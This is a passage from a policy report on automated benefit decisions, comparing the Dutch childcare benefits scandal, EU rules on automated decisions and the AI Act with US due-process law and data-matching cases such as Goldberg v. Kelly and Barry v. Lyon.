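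The official then decided whether to approve, reduce or stop the allowance. Under Dutch law, the official had to send a letter asking for any missing information and, if the parent did not respond, a reminder with a new deadline. The official could stop the payment only after that deadline had passed. In some of its procedures, the benefits service instead used a "stop-reminder letter", which reminded parents and stopped their payment at the same time.

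The best evidence on these reviews comes from the benefits service's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). Staff examined 2,400 old files, half selected by the model and half by other checks. Two professors reviewed the method and results. The sample included 100 childcare claims that the model had selected and an official had then stopped.

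Officials had written to 92 of these 100 families. In 88 cases they recorded no answer or an incomplete one, and they sent a reminder in only six of those. Most of these were therefore no-response stops, made without the second chance the law required. Thirty of the 100 families objected or asked for a revision, and 21 of them succeeded. This 70% success rate can't be applied to all the stops, because families with a strong case are more likely to object, but many families evidently could have kept their money if someone had reached them before the payments stopped.

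Some of the supposedly missing answers may have reached the service. The ministry admits that the service lost documents or failed to record them properly, and that officials then wrongly corrected allowances. A telephone call might have revealed this, but officials called the family or another party, such as the childcare provider, in only 15 of the 100 cases.

In 91 of the 100 cases, the official also marked the parents for future manual checks. Their new claims and changes then all went to an official automatically, whatever their score. According to the study, one purpose was to prevent people from undoing the result of the review. A parent who had found the missing document and applied again could therefore face another delay.

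By November 2019 the service also had such a backlog of objections and complaints that it moved the officials who reviewed the model's selections to that work. It stopped running the model because nobody was left to do the reviews, and abandoned it for good only in July 2020, over privacy law.

### Small errors and full repayment

The largest debts came from the way officials and judges interpreted the law. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill. If they could not prove they had paid their full share, officials could treat them as entitled to nothing and reclaim the whole allowance for the year.

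Suppose that childcare costs €12,000 a year, the allowance covers €10,000, and the parents should pay €2,000 but pay €1,900. Under the strict interpretation, they owed the state €10,000 because they were €100 short. Reducing the allowance in proportion to the bill they had actually paid would have given

€10,000 × (1 − 11,900 / 12,000) = €83

The law on income-related benefits had no hardship clause that would let officials make exceptions. For years, the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld demands for full repayment. In October 2019 it reversed its position and ruled that the tax administration could consider whether a repayment was proportionate. Until then, parents who challenged a full repayment were likely to lose even if the judge believed they had made an honest mistake.

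Officials reclaimed an average of 45% of the allowance on childcare claims selected by the model. The service also labelled some parents as having acted with "intent or gross negligence", which could deprive them of a personal repayment plan. For certain periods, it applied this label to any debt above a set amount, without separate evidence of intent. Officials gave the label in 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare cases selected by the model, or 12%, but in fewer than 1% of the housing benefit cases, perhaps partly because childcare debts were larger.

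### How much the model contributed

The model can't have caused the whole scandal, because the strict repayment demands began years before it was introduced. A team known by its Dutch initials, CAF, also did great damage through separate investigations. It looked for childcare agencies that organised fraud and then treated the agencies' customers as suspects.

In its best-known case, the team investigated a childminding agency in Eindhoven. Officials visited 16 of its childminders and found no evidence of fraud. In April 2014 they nevertheless classified 317 of the agency's customers as fraudsters. Almost all of these customers had dual nationality. The team assumed that 80% of the parents in such cases were guilty and 20% innocent, but it had no figures to support this. The Eindhoven parents came under suspicion because they used the agency, whether or not their individual scores were high.

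The two systems overlapped. The Ministerie van Financiën told parliament in December 2021 that the benefits service had not used the model in CAF investigations, but corrected this statement four months later. A screening team had added risk scores to its assessments of suspected fraud and could pass them on to the investigators. PricewaterhouseCoopers, an accounting firm, later examined the use of scores in joint projects with other agencies and found that it had not led directly to corrections or stops.

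The benefits service's study compared childcare claims the model selected with claims that officials had reviewed because the allowance was high. This comparison can help distinguish the model's role from that of the treatment that followed.

| Childcare files | Selected by the model | Selected for a high allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Official asked for information | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 |
| No answer or an incomplete one | 221 of 448 | 197 of 499 |
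| Official then sent a reminder | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Parents objected or asked for a revision | 67 of 600 | 81 of 600 |
| Objection or request succeeded | 46 of 67 | 51 of 81 |
| Official marked the parents for future manual checks | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
| Parents later recognised as victims of the scandal | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |

For each column, the researchers chose 100 stopped allowances, 200 reduced, 100 unchanged and 100 increased, plus 100 files of recognised victims, so the percentages don't describe all reviews. The comparison between columns is still informative. Families the model selected were about as likely to become recognised victims as families selected because they received a lot of money, and officials often skipped the reminder in both groups.

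The study found no sign that the model's selections received harsher treatment. This is probably right, but it is a limited defence, because both groups could have received equally bad treatment. The study did not examine whether the stops were correct or whether the model had chosen the right people. The comparison group was also not entirely independent, since the service had used the model's data preparation for those checks.

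The model influenced whom officials reviewed. The ministry's analysis of about 79,000 people reviewed between 2014 and 2019 found that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented. Some of this is expected, because poorer families receive larger allowances and their mistakes cost more, but the ministry could not rule out that bias also contributed. A foreign single parent was therefore more likely to enter a procedure in which one missing document could cost them a year's allowance.

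Officials reduced or stopped between 60% and 70% of the allowances the model selected. This figure is not comparable with the 39% of closed enquiries in which HMRC found the family ineligible, because the Dutch figure includes reductions, penalties for trivial errors and stops for unanswered letters. It measures how often officials changed an allowance under the strict rules of the time, so the model's precision remains unknown.

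### Findings, fines and compensation

The data protection authority found three violations of privacy law. The benefits service had kept the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, which it did not need. It had used nationality in the risk model, although less intrusive information would have been enough. It had also used nationality to look for organised fraud. The authority judged the last two practices discriminatory.

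Nationality has some bearing on the allowance, since foreigners qualify only if they live in the country lawfully, but the model did not check whether they did. A Swedish parent registered with a Dutch municipality met the residence condition just as a Dutch parent did, yet got a higher risk score. In 2017 the tax administration had also told the authority that it held no data on second nationalities and did not select people for checks by nationality. The head of the benefits service acknowledged in 2019 that this was not correct or complete.

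In November 2021, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) fined the tax administration €2.75 million for these violations. A second fine, of €3.7 million, followed in 2022 for the tax administration's blacklist of suspected fraudsters. One part of the state paid both fines to another, and the families received none of the money.

A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), in February 2024. According to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, the inquiry found that the model lacked statistically relevant indicators and did not correct for bias, and that its use led to unequal treatment and stigma. The inquiry also criticised officials for confusing the risk of an error with the risk of fraud. The model was trained on examples of correct and incorrect claims, so a high score did not show whether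 a parent had meant to deceive.

The government began compensating parents in 2020. Recognised victims receive at least €30,000 and can claim more if they lost more. By 2025 the recovery agency had recognised over 40,000 parents, compared with an early estimate of 26,000. The work continued into 2026, with many parents still waiting for a decision on their additional losses.

As of January 2024, about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people selected by the model were recognised as victims. They would make up roughly one in seven of all the victims, although the counts come from different dates, and some of the 5,500 will have been harmed by something other than the model. At the end of 2024, the government had not decided whether to compensate people just for having been selected.

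### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Stopping a benefit clearly counts as a significant decision. Britain kept the same rule until February 2026.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most for benefits. The Netherlands has used it in Article 40 of its GDPR implementation act, which permits fully automated decisions that are necessary for a legal duty or a public task, unless they rely on profiling.

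Profiling here means placing people in categories and judging them by the characteristics of the group. The Dutch legislature considered a program that applies fixed legal conditions to facts about one person less dangerous than profiling, and saw no need for a human to take part in such decisions. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepted this for the ordinary childcare system, in which software awarded, paid and reclaimed allowances without an official's involvement. It considered the safeguards sufficient because parents could object and appeal afterwards.

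Dutch law allows a rule engine to end an allowance on its own, provided that it relies on the individual's own data and fixed rules. This is a significant gap for anyone who wants a person to decide before a payment stops. The law is stricter with statistical models than with data matching, but a match to the wrong person's car can leave a family without food just as a model's error can.

The word "solely" also limits the law's reach. Guidance from the European data protection authorities requires human involvement to be meaningful and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the result. A clerk who approves whatever the computer proposes does not count. The Dutch officials opened the file, requested evidence and left some allowances unchanged, all without knowing the score, so it would be difficult to argue that the model alone had decided to stop a payment.

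### The SCHUFA ruling

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end of an automated process. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, which calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but the company would explain only its general method. It argued that it had only produced the score and that the lender had made the decision.

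The court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to start, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. If only the lender's final step counted as the decision, the applicant would have no useful protection, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. The court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so it protects people even if they don't invoke it.

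The ruling concerned private contracts and a score that one company passed to another. Its reasoning can extend to public benefits because Article 22 also covers public authorities. It is harder to determine which Dutch decision would have drawn strongly on a score.

Officials never saw the score, so the decision to stop an allowance did not depend on it, but the decision to delay one depended on it almost entirely. Each month the software automatically released most payments and held back the claims with the highest scores before any official had examined them. The delay could well be a "similarly significant" effect for a parent waiting months for a first payment. Because the score was a form of profiling, the general Dutch exemption for automated decisions would not have covered the decision to delay.

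I think this is the strongest argument that the model broke Article 22, though no court has tested it. It would apply equally to any system that freezes a payment as soon as a model flags it and leaves the review for later. Its effect in the Dutch case would have been narrow. The service would have had to pay new claims as usual during the review, find a specific legal basis for the delay, or ask an official to approve each delay. Payments that were stopped at the end of a review would still have been stopped.

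### The AI Act's rules for benefits

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Nowak (2026) points out in *AllotNet* that this category covers organisations acting on behalf of a public authority but not a charity deciding whom to help with its own money.

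The Dutch model would probably be on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems. The Act exempts some listed systems that only prepare a human assessment, but not those that profile people, as the Dutch model did. Its operators therefore could not use the exemption by arguing that the model only chose which claims to check.

The AI Act may not cover simpler software at all. According to its introduction, the Act's definition of AI should not include systems that only carry out rules written by people. Britain's travel match and Australia's penalty software seem much closer to such systems than to machine learning. Telangana's software would have been closer to the definition, because it used machine learning to determine which records belonged together.

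Articles 14 and 26 are especially relevant to the families. Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the authority using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The authority must also tell the people concerned that it is using such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

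Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use the system. The assessment must identify who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow, how people will oversee the system and where those affected can complain. Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

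These rules come too late for the Dutch families and do not yet apply. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed them. The new date for the uses on the Act's list, including benefits, is 2 December 2027. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they were already using comply.

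### Would a person have had to decide first?

The table applies each rule to the Dutch reviews as if it had been in force at the time.

| Rule | Would it have required a person to decide before the payment stopped? |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Yes for a stop based on profiling alone, but officials were already deciding |
| Article 40 of the Dutch act | No, it permits fully automated stops under fixed rules |
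| SCHUFA ruling | Possibly for the delay to new claims, but not for stops after a review |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No, they require capable oversight of the system, not a decision in every case |
| AI Act, Article 27 | No, it requires an assessment before the system goes into use |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No, it provides an explanation after the decision |

Some of these rules could still have helped. Anyone honestly carrying out an assessment under Article 27 would have had to address the nationality indicator and the months without payment. If they had looked beyond the software, they might also have found that officials were reclaiming whole allowances over small errors. The benefits service did not approve a data protection assessment for the model until March 2021, more than a year after it last used the model.

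An explanation under Article 86 would have helped less. A mother who learned that distance and a low contribution had raised her score would still not know which document the official had failed to find. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues more generally that people need access to the evidence and a way to test the system with different inputs. In a sample of 168 legal disputes over algorithms, challengers with some access to the evidence won 101 of 109 resolved cases, while those with none won one of 11. Stewart cautions that selection probably explains much of the difference. Eleven cases are also very few, and one person did all the coding. Still, the distinction between understanding a decision and being able to disprove it fits the Dutch files well.

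Nowak proposes a rule that software allocating aid may queue cases for human review but may never reject anyone by itself. The Dutch model followed that rule for more than six years. Nowak does not claim that human oversight is a guarantee, and the Dutch case shows why it isn't. Officials could leave a payment running, but many worked under instructions and court rulings that treated a small error as grounds for taking away the whole benefit, and an official who applies such a rule strictly offers a family little more than a program would.

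The existing duty to send a reminder and wait for the deadline would have better protected the 88 families in the sample who had not fully answered. It applied whenever payments were stopped for missing information, whether the claim had been selected by a model, a staff member or at random, but the service did not follow it. The general duty to hear people first offered weaker protection, because Dutch administrative law lets authorities skip the hearing for financial decisions if an objection can fully undo the damage later. Repayment cannot fully undo the damage for a parent who lost a job because the childcare ended.

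### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital law. The current text begins with a right not to be subject to automated decisions and then lists the exceptions. The proposed text would begin with the cases in which such decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision.

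The Commission presents this as a clarification. Critics fear it would weaken the general prohibition that the court recognised in the SCHUFA case. The immediate effect on benefits would be small, because authorities rely on the exception for national law, which would remain, rather than the one for contracts. The proposal is separate from the amendment that delayed the AI Act. The current Article 22 continues to apply unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt a new one.

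## Notice and hearing before aid stops in the United States

American constitutional law is more concerned with timing than the European rules, which mostly concern whether a human took part in a decision. Since 1970, people on welfare have had a right to a hearing before their payments end, whether a caseworker or a computer raised the doubt about their claim. The Supreme Court declined to extend that right to disability insurance in 1976, and Congress added rules for data matches in 1988. These rules would have forbidden many of the payment stops in the other four countries, but they mostly protect people who receive a letter, understand it and object in time.

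### Goldberg v. Kelly and the right to a hearing

In the late 1960s, 20 New Yorkers sued officials who had ended their welfare payments, or were about to, without notice or a hearing. One of them, Juan DeJesus, lost his payments because he refused counselling for drug addiction, though he said he did not use drugs. His payments resumed the day after he filed his complaint, but nobody determined whether he used drugs.

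After the lawsuits began, New York City introduced a procedure that first required a caseworker to discuss any doubts about eligibility with the recipient. If a supervisor agreed that the person no longer qualified, the city sent a letter explaining why. The recipient then had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file, and could send that official a written statement. If the official upheld the decision, payments stopped at once. Recipients could then ask for a full hearing before an independent state officer, and would receive the withheld money if they won.

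Few of the families in the earlier cases got this much protection before their payments stopped. The U.S. Supreme Court still held the procedure unconstitutional in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), because recipients could not speak to the official who made the decision or question the witnesses against them. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking a person's property without due process of law, and the Court treated welfare as a legal right of people who met its conditions.

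The timing mattered because stopping welfare during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". That person then has to spend the day finding food instead of preparing a case, and back pay after a successful appeal does not undo this.

The hearing could be less formal than a trial, but the state had to give timely notice with detailed reasons and let the person present evidence orally and question any witnesses. It also had to allow a lawyer to attend, though it did not have to provide one. The official deciding the case had to base the decision on evidence presented at the hearing and could not have taken part in the original decision. The Court insisted on an oral hearing because many recipients could not write well enough to defend themselves. It also doubted that a caseworker who had gathered the evidence against someone would present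 that person's side fairly.

The state also had to disclose its evidence so that the recipient could show it was untrue. For a data match, this means telling the household which record conflicts with its claim and what that record contains. The household could question the official who relies on the database, since the database itself can't be cross-examined. This rule would be harder to apply to a risk score, which doesn't identify a specific record.

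Justice Hugo Black dissented, arguing that officials had enrolled many people in haste and that some of them were ineligible or dishonest. He said the ruling would force the government to keep paying these people until it held a hearing, and that most would have no property from which to recover the money. The majority conceded that the state would probably never get the money back, but said the state could limit the loss by holding hearings promptly and using its staff well.

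New York's own rules required a hearing within 10 working days of a request and a decision within 12 more, but the state's lawyers conceded that it missed these limits. Delays leave entitled families without money for longer if payments stop before the hearing, and the state pays ineligible families for longer if payments continue.

### Mathews v. Eldridge and the three factors

Black also complained that the majority had weighed competing interests, and that nobody could predict the result the next time. Six years later, the Court weighed them differently in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976). That case concerned disability insurance, which workers and employers finance through payroll taxes.

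Eldridge had received the benefit since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain. In March 1972 the state agency sent him a questionnaire, and he answered that his condition had not improved. The agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to him that it had tentatively concluded he was no longer disabled. It gave its reasons and invited more evidence. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence. The Social Security Administration ended his benefit after July. Eldridge sued, relying on the New York ruling to argue that he should have had a hearing before his benefit stopped, and won in two lower courts.

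The Supreme Court reversed those decisions by six votes to two. It set out three factors for deciding what procedure the Constitution requires:

1. the private interest that the official action will affect
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and how much an additional safeguard would reduce that risk
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the additional safeguard

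On the first factor, the Court reasoned that disability insurance does not depend on financial need, so a person who loses it may have savings, a working spouse or a private pension. Those left with nothing could apply for welfare. On the second, it considered medical reports more reliable than the contested testimony common in welfare cases, and easier to judge on paper. On the third, it expected that almost everyone would request a hearing if payments continued while they waited, and that the cost might eventually fall on other claimants because money for social programmes is limited.

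The first of these arguments is the weakest. The Court acknowledged that families of disabled workers typically had modest resources, and that someone too disabled to work could hardly take a temporary job. People also waited more than a year after payments ended for a decision following a hearing. Someone whose benefit was wrongly stopped would have needed considerable savings to live on during that wait.

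The two sides disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Officials reversed 58.6% of the reconsidered decisions that people appealed, but only 3.3% by the broadest measure. The higher rate covers only people who appealed, and the lower one doesn't count wrongful stops that nobody challenged. The Court found neither rate decisive, partly because people could submit new evidence on appeal.

In Mathews, the Court allowed benefits to end without a prior oral hearing. Before his payments ended, Eldridge saw the agency's reasons, had access to the evidence and could reply in writing. The Court relied on those steps when it decided that he did not also need an oral hearing, so the ruling does not support stopping benefits without notice.

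### Applying the test to software

For means-tested food or cash aid, the first factor is as strong as it was in 1970. It would be somewhat weaker for British Child Benefit, which goes to families at many income levels, although some of them are poor.

The second factor depends on precision, the share of flags that are correct. The Court asked how a procedure works across cases generally, so a high rate of wrong flags would matter more than a few shocking mistakes. In the first British rollout, the family turned out to be eligible in about six in ten completed cases, and many of those families could have explained the travel record if HMRC had asked first.

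A data match may concern the wrong person, as it did for the Telangana rickshaw puller, whereas the doctors in Mathews had examined the person they were writing about. This weakens the argument an agency could make that a match, like those medical reports, is documentary evidence and needs no oral hearing. Many flags still wouldn't need a formal hearing, because a telephone call or a copy of a ferry ticket would settle them.

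The third factor can be illustrated with the invented example from earlier in this report, in which software flags 16,000 ineligible households and 29,400 entitled ones. Suppose that the agency gives everyone a month's notice and a caseworker review. It pays one extra month of p dollars to each ineligible household and spends c dollars on each review. If the safeguard saves a share r of the entitled households from a wrongful stop, it is worth its cost when the average harm of such a stop is greater than

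(16,000 × p + 45,400 × c) / (29,400 × r)

If the payment is $200, a review costs $50 and every entitled household is protected, the result is $186. If only half of those households respond to the notice, it is $372. A family that misses a month's food money and falls behind on rent could easily suffer more harm than that.

The result changes if software first removes 90% of the wrong flags by checking a second source. Only 2,940 entitled households would still be wrongly flagged, so the harm to each must exceed about $1,410 to justify the same safeguard, ignoring the cost of the second check. Better data therefore weaken the constitutional argument for reviewing every case, which seems right. Most of the safeguard's cost is then the extra month of benefits paid to ineligible households. An agency can recover some of that money, and can reduce the cost by reviewing cases faster.

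Courts don't decide cases with this formula. The Supreme Court wrote that financial cost alone is not decisive and that judges should give substantial weight to the good-faith views of the officials who run a programme. Deferring to those officials is hard to justify when their agency has never measured how often its flags are wrong.

### The 1988 rules for data matches

In 1977 the federal government began Project Match, which compared its payroll records with welfare records to find employees receiving improper payments. More matches followed, and Congress became concerned that people would lose benefits because of inaccurate data, without a fair procedure. It passed the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act in 1988. According to *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (Ortiz, 2022), a report for Congress, the Act regulates matches that other laws allow and created no new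 power to match records.

The main protection is in section 552a(p) of Title 5 of the U.S. Code. An agency may not suspend, terminate or reduce a payment under a federal benefit programme because of a match until it has independently verified the information, the person has received a notice that contains the findings and explains how to contest them, and the time to respond has run out. The person has 30 days from the date the agency sends the notice, unless the programme sets its own response period. In that case the programme's period applies, even if it is shorter.

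Verification means investigating and confirming the specific facts behind the decision. Suppose federal tax data show interest from a $9,000 savings account in the name of a woman on a means-tested benefit. The agency must confirm the amount, find out whether she can actually use the money, and establish when she had it. If the money belongs to her mother, and the woman's name is on the account only so that she can pay her mother's bills, she may still qualify even though the match is accurate.

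HMRC's first rollout would have failed this test because it suspended payments based on a travel record alone. A system that ended a family's food assistance because of a car, without checking who owned it, would also fail. But the Act does not expressly require a person to do the checking, so an agency could try to satisfy it by consulting a second, independent database.

The Act also requires the agencies to sign a written agreement before a match begins. The agreement sets out the purpose, the legal authority, the records to be used, the expected savings and any assessments of the data's accuracy. A Data Integrity Board within the federal agency approves the agreement, which lasts up to 18 months and can be extended once for a year. An agency must stop supplying data if it has reason to believe that the recipient is ignoring the verification rules.

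The table compares what the three sources of law require before a payment stops.

| Source of law | What it covers | What must happen before the stop | What the household has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | Welfare based on financial need | Notice with reasons and, on request, an oral hearing | Ask for the hearing |
| Mathews | Disability insurance, with a test for other benefits | In Eldridge's case, notice, access to the evidence and a chance to reply in writing | Reply |
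| 1988 Act | Certain matches that involve federal records | Independent verification, notice of the findings and time to contest them | Nothing to get the verification, but it must reply to contest the findings |

The verification duty is the only one of these protections that helps a household that never answers. The Act may therefore be more useful than a right to a hearing for someone who is ill, has moved or cannot follow an official letter.

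### Gaps in the 1988 Act

The Act has large gaps. According to Ortiz, it covers computerised comparisons used to run federal benefit programmes or to examine federal personnel and payroll records. The match must involve at least two federal agencies, or a federal agency and a state or local one. The Act does not cover manual comparisons or matches with data from private companies, and it protects only the records of citizens and permanent residents. Government auditors found in 2014 that agencies disagreed about which of their matches the Act covered, partly because the official guidance was unclear.

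Congress also exempted several kinds of match, including some by inspectors general (internal watchdogs for fraud and waste) and some by the Social Security Administration involving prisoners. The Department of Justice's copy of the Act lists exceptions for criminal or civil investigations of named people and for various matches of tax information, including some used to seize tax refunds.

The verification rule has two exceptions. An agency can act without the full notice period if it determines that waiting may endanger public health or safety, which would rarely apply to a benefit payment. The second, more important exception allows a Data Integrity Board to waive independent verification if the match contains only a recipient's identity and the amount that another federal benefit programme paid, and the board has a high degree of confidence in the data. This is sensible for most such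 records, because the paying agency should know how much it paid. The household must still get notice and time to respond.

Someone harmed by a violation can sue the federal agency. If the agency acted intentionally or willfully, the United States must pay the actual damages, with a minimum of $1,000. This remedy, as worded, does not cover state agencies, which run much of American welfare, so a family whose benefits were stopped by a state would probably have to rely on another law.

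### Barry v. Lyon

Michigan's food-aid system tested these protections. The federal Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps people on low incomes buy food. Federal law excludes people fleeing a felony charge, but Michigan excluded anyone with an outstanding felony warrant, a court order for arrest on a serious charge.

The state enforced this rule with software that compared its list of benefit recipients with a state police database of warrants. When the software found a match, it closed the case and generated a letter. It applied simple rules and made no predictions. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, describes the results in *Barry v. Lyon* (2016).

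Walter Barry, a man with a mental disability, lived with his mother in Detroit and received $186 a month in food aid. In December 2012 the state notified him by letter that his benefit would end on 1 February because of a "criminal justice disqualification". His mother asked for a hearing and took him to the police, who fingerprinted him and confirmed in writing that he had no criminal history with their department. On 31 January, before he had missed any payments, a judge in the benefits system found that the state could not support the disqualification and ordered it to keep paying him.

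So far, notice and a hearing had worked as the Supreme Court intended. But the warrant stayed in the police database. In May an employee of the state's inspector general reported personally verifying it there, and a caseworker wrote that they "had to follow procedure and close the case again". His mother requested another hearing. Before it took place, another letter said his benefits would end on 1 July, and this time the July payment did not arrive. He sued in federal court on 24 July and received the money the next day.

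The warrant dated from 1989. Barry's brother had given Barry's name when he was arrested, and the record had stayed under the wrong name for almost 25 years. The employee who "verified" the warrant had only checked the same database again, which could confirm that the record existed but not that it referred to Walter Barry. Barry's fingerprints showed that it did not, but the police record still wasn't corrected. In September 2014 the inspector general's office called his mother and said he had outstanding warrants. She took him to the police for the third time, and his name was still in the system.

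Another plaintiff, Donitha Copeland, lost $200 a month over a warrant for bad cheques in Kalamazoo, a city she had never visited. Someone had stolen her identity. She travelled there with the help of a volunteer lawyer, turned herself in and spent eight hours in jail. The court dismissed the charges after photographs showed that another person had written the cheques.

Michigan's match would have been unlawful even if every warrant had belonged to the right person. Federal law disqualified people only if they were fleeing to avoid prosecution and the police were actively seeking them. A person may not know about an old warrant, and the police may have no plans to enforce it. The Sixth Circuit held that Michigan had added its own condition to a federal programme. As in Australia, the software applied a simpler rule than the law required, but in Michigan the state legislature had written the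 simpler rule.

The letters also violated the Constitution. They told people to contact the police, but did not identify the household member, the warrant, the charge or the police force that had issued the warrant. The phrase "criminal justice disqualification" could refer to any of five rules. Staff had instructions not to reveal that someone was on the warrant list, so calling the benefits office did not help. The letters did not explain that some people would have to reapply after clearing up the problem. Barry knew he had a right to a hearing, but he could not know what to disprove there.

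Michigan argued that the harm came from errors in the police database and from people's failure to correct them. The judges rejected this because the benefits agency had chosen to end food aid based on those records and had sent the inadequate letters. If Michigan had won this argument, agencies could have escaped responsibility for wrongly ending aid by blaming the department that supplied the data.

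The court decided the case under SNAP law and the Constitution. The 1988 Act probably did not apply, since Michigan was comparing one set of state records with another. If it had applied, the state would have had to verify the information independently before closing the case, whether or not Barry's mother had asked for a hearing. Reading the same entry twice would not have met that requirement.

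The district court ordered Michigan to stop disqualifying people solely because of a warrant and to send proper notices. The ACLU of Michigan, which represented the plaintiffs, put the number of people affected at about 20,000 and the back payments at an estimated $60 million in *Food Assistance Cut Off Without Due Process*. That averages about $3,000 each, or 15 months of food aid at $200 a month. According to the ACLU of Michigan, the state wrote to about 18,200 people in January 2017, though some of those letters denied back payments. *Barry v. Corrigan*, an account of the litigation by Ripberger, Ehrenreich and Parker, reports that the court was still supervising compliance in April 2020.

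### A California case in which the county was right

Barry's case shows why payments should continue while someone contests a stop. A San Diego County case shows what this costs when the agency is right. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) reproduces much of the hearing decision. The man in the case lived alone and received CalFresh, California's version of SNAP.

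| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 April | The man applies for CalFresh |
| 27 April | He receives his first unemployment payment |
| 11 June | A match report shows the unemployment benefit |
| 30 June | The county sends notice that CalFresh will end |
| 6 July | He requests a hearing |
| 31 July | The date on which the county planned to stop CalFresh |
| 16 September | He has his hearing by telephone |

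The man worked 14 hours a week at a Target shop for $12 an hour. The county converted his pay for two weeks, $336, into a monthly amount by multiplying it by 2.167. It did the same with his unemployment benefit of $900 every two weeks:

($336 × 2.167) + ($900 × 2.167) = $728.11 + $1,950.30 = $2,678.41

The gross income limit for one person was ordinarily $1,354 a month, or $2,082 for some households. His income was above both, so the county was right that he no longer qualified.

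The county could act on the match report without investigating it, because California treats these reports as "Verified Upon Receipt". This resembles the 1988 Act's exception for benefit amounts, although the Act would apply only if the match met its other conditions. The policy did no harm here because the man agreed that he had received the money. It would have been dangerous if the record had belonged to someone else with a similar name, because the notice and the hearing would have been the man's only protection.

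He requested the hearing 25 days before the planned stop, so his CalFresh payments continued while he waited. Americans call this "aid paid pending". The hearing took place 47 days after the planned stop, which suggests he received payments for at least August and September, though the decision doesn't give the amount. He acknowledged that he might have to repay the money if he lost.

The cost was therefore modest for the county, but a $400 debt could be serious for him because he worked 14 hours a week and expected his unemployment benefit to end. Someone who is entitled to food aid but unsure of winning may decline continued payments for fear of the debt. The safeguard works best for people who are confident that the agency is wrong, and an official letter full of regulations makes it harder to be confident.

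The county could have avoided most of the extra cost. It had 25 days between the request and the planned stop, and a hearing in that time would have required no extra payment. The facts were not in dispute. The man objected because somebody had told him that unemployment benefit would not count as income. A caseworker could have corrected this in a short telephone call during the 19 days between the match report and the notice. Under the old New York procedure, a caseworker had to have that conversation with recipients before the city proposed to end their aid.

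Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla used the case to test software that checks whether an agency's stated reason is legally valid. A language model translates the regulations and the reason into logical statements, and a second program checks whether they are consistent. In 50 CalFresh cases, the software usually accepted the original decision and detected a contradiction when the researchers reversed the outcome. This was an easy test, since giving someone benefits because their income is too high is plainly contradictory.

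Such a tool might have caught Michigan's legal error of equating having a warrant with fleeing. It would not have caught the mistake about Barry's identity, because a letter can apply the law correctly and still rely on facts about someone else.

### Medicaid and the wrong household

Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, is harder for software to handle because people can qualify in many ways, such as through low income, pregnancy, disability or past receipt of another benefit. Someone who no longer qualifies in one way may still qualify in another.

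Tennessee introduced a new Medicaid eligibility system, built by Deloitte, in 2019. In August 2024, a federal district judge ruled in the class action *A.M.C. v. Smith* that the state had violated Medicaid law, the constitutional right to due process and disability discrimination law. One of the main faults was that the state had ended people's coverage without properly considering every category in which they might qualify. A right to appeal does little to fix this, because families are unlikely to argue for a category they have never heard of.

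A more widespread error came to light in 2023, when states resumed regular Medicaid renewals after a pandemic pause. Federal rules require a state to check its own data first, automatically renew coverage for each person who still qualifies, and ask for paperwork only when the data are not enough. Children usually have a higher income limit than their parents, so a mother may need to send a form when her daughter does not.

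Software in many states decided whether to renew coverage automatically for the household as a whole, rather than for each member. If it could not automatically renew a mother's coverage, it sent a form for both her and her daughter. If nobody returned the form, both lost coverage for not responding, even though the state already had enough data to renew the daughter's. Indiana's automated welfare system had also cut families off over missing paperwork in the late 2000s.

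In September 2023 the federal Medicaid agency announced that about 30 states had this problem and that nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, would get their coverage back. It had told states to pause the affected terminations until they fixed their systems. Individual hearings would have been a slow way to find the fault, because each family would have seen only an unanswered form that looked like its own mistake. Anyone who checked how the software handled a parent and child with different eligibility limits could have seen the pattern.

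### Checks for the new work requirement

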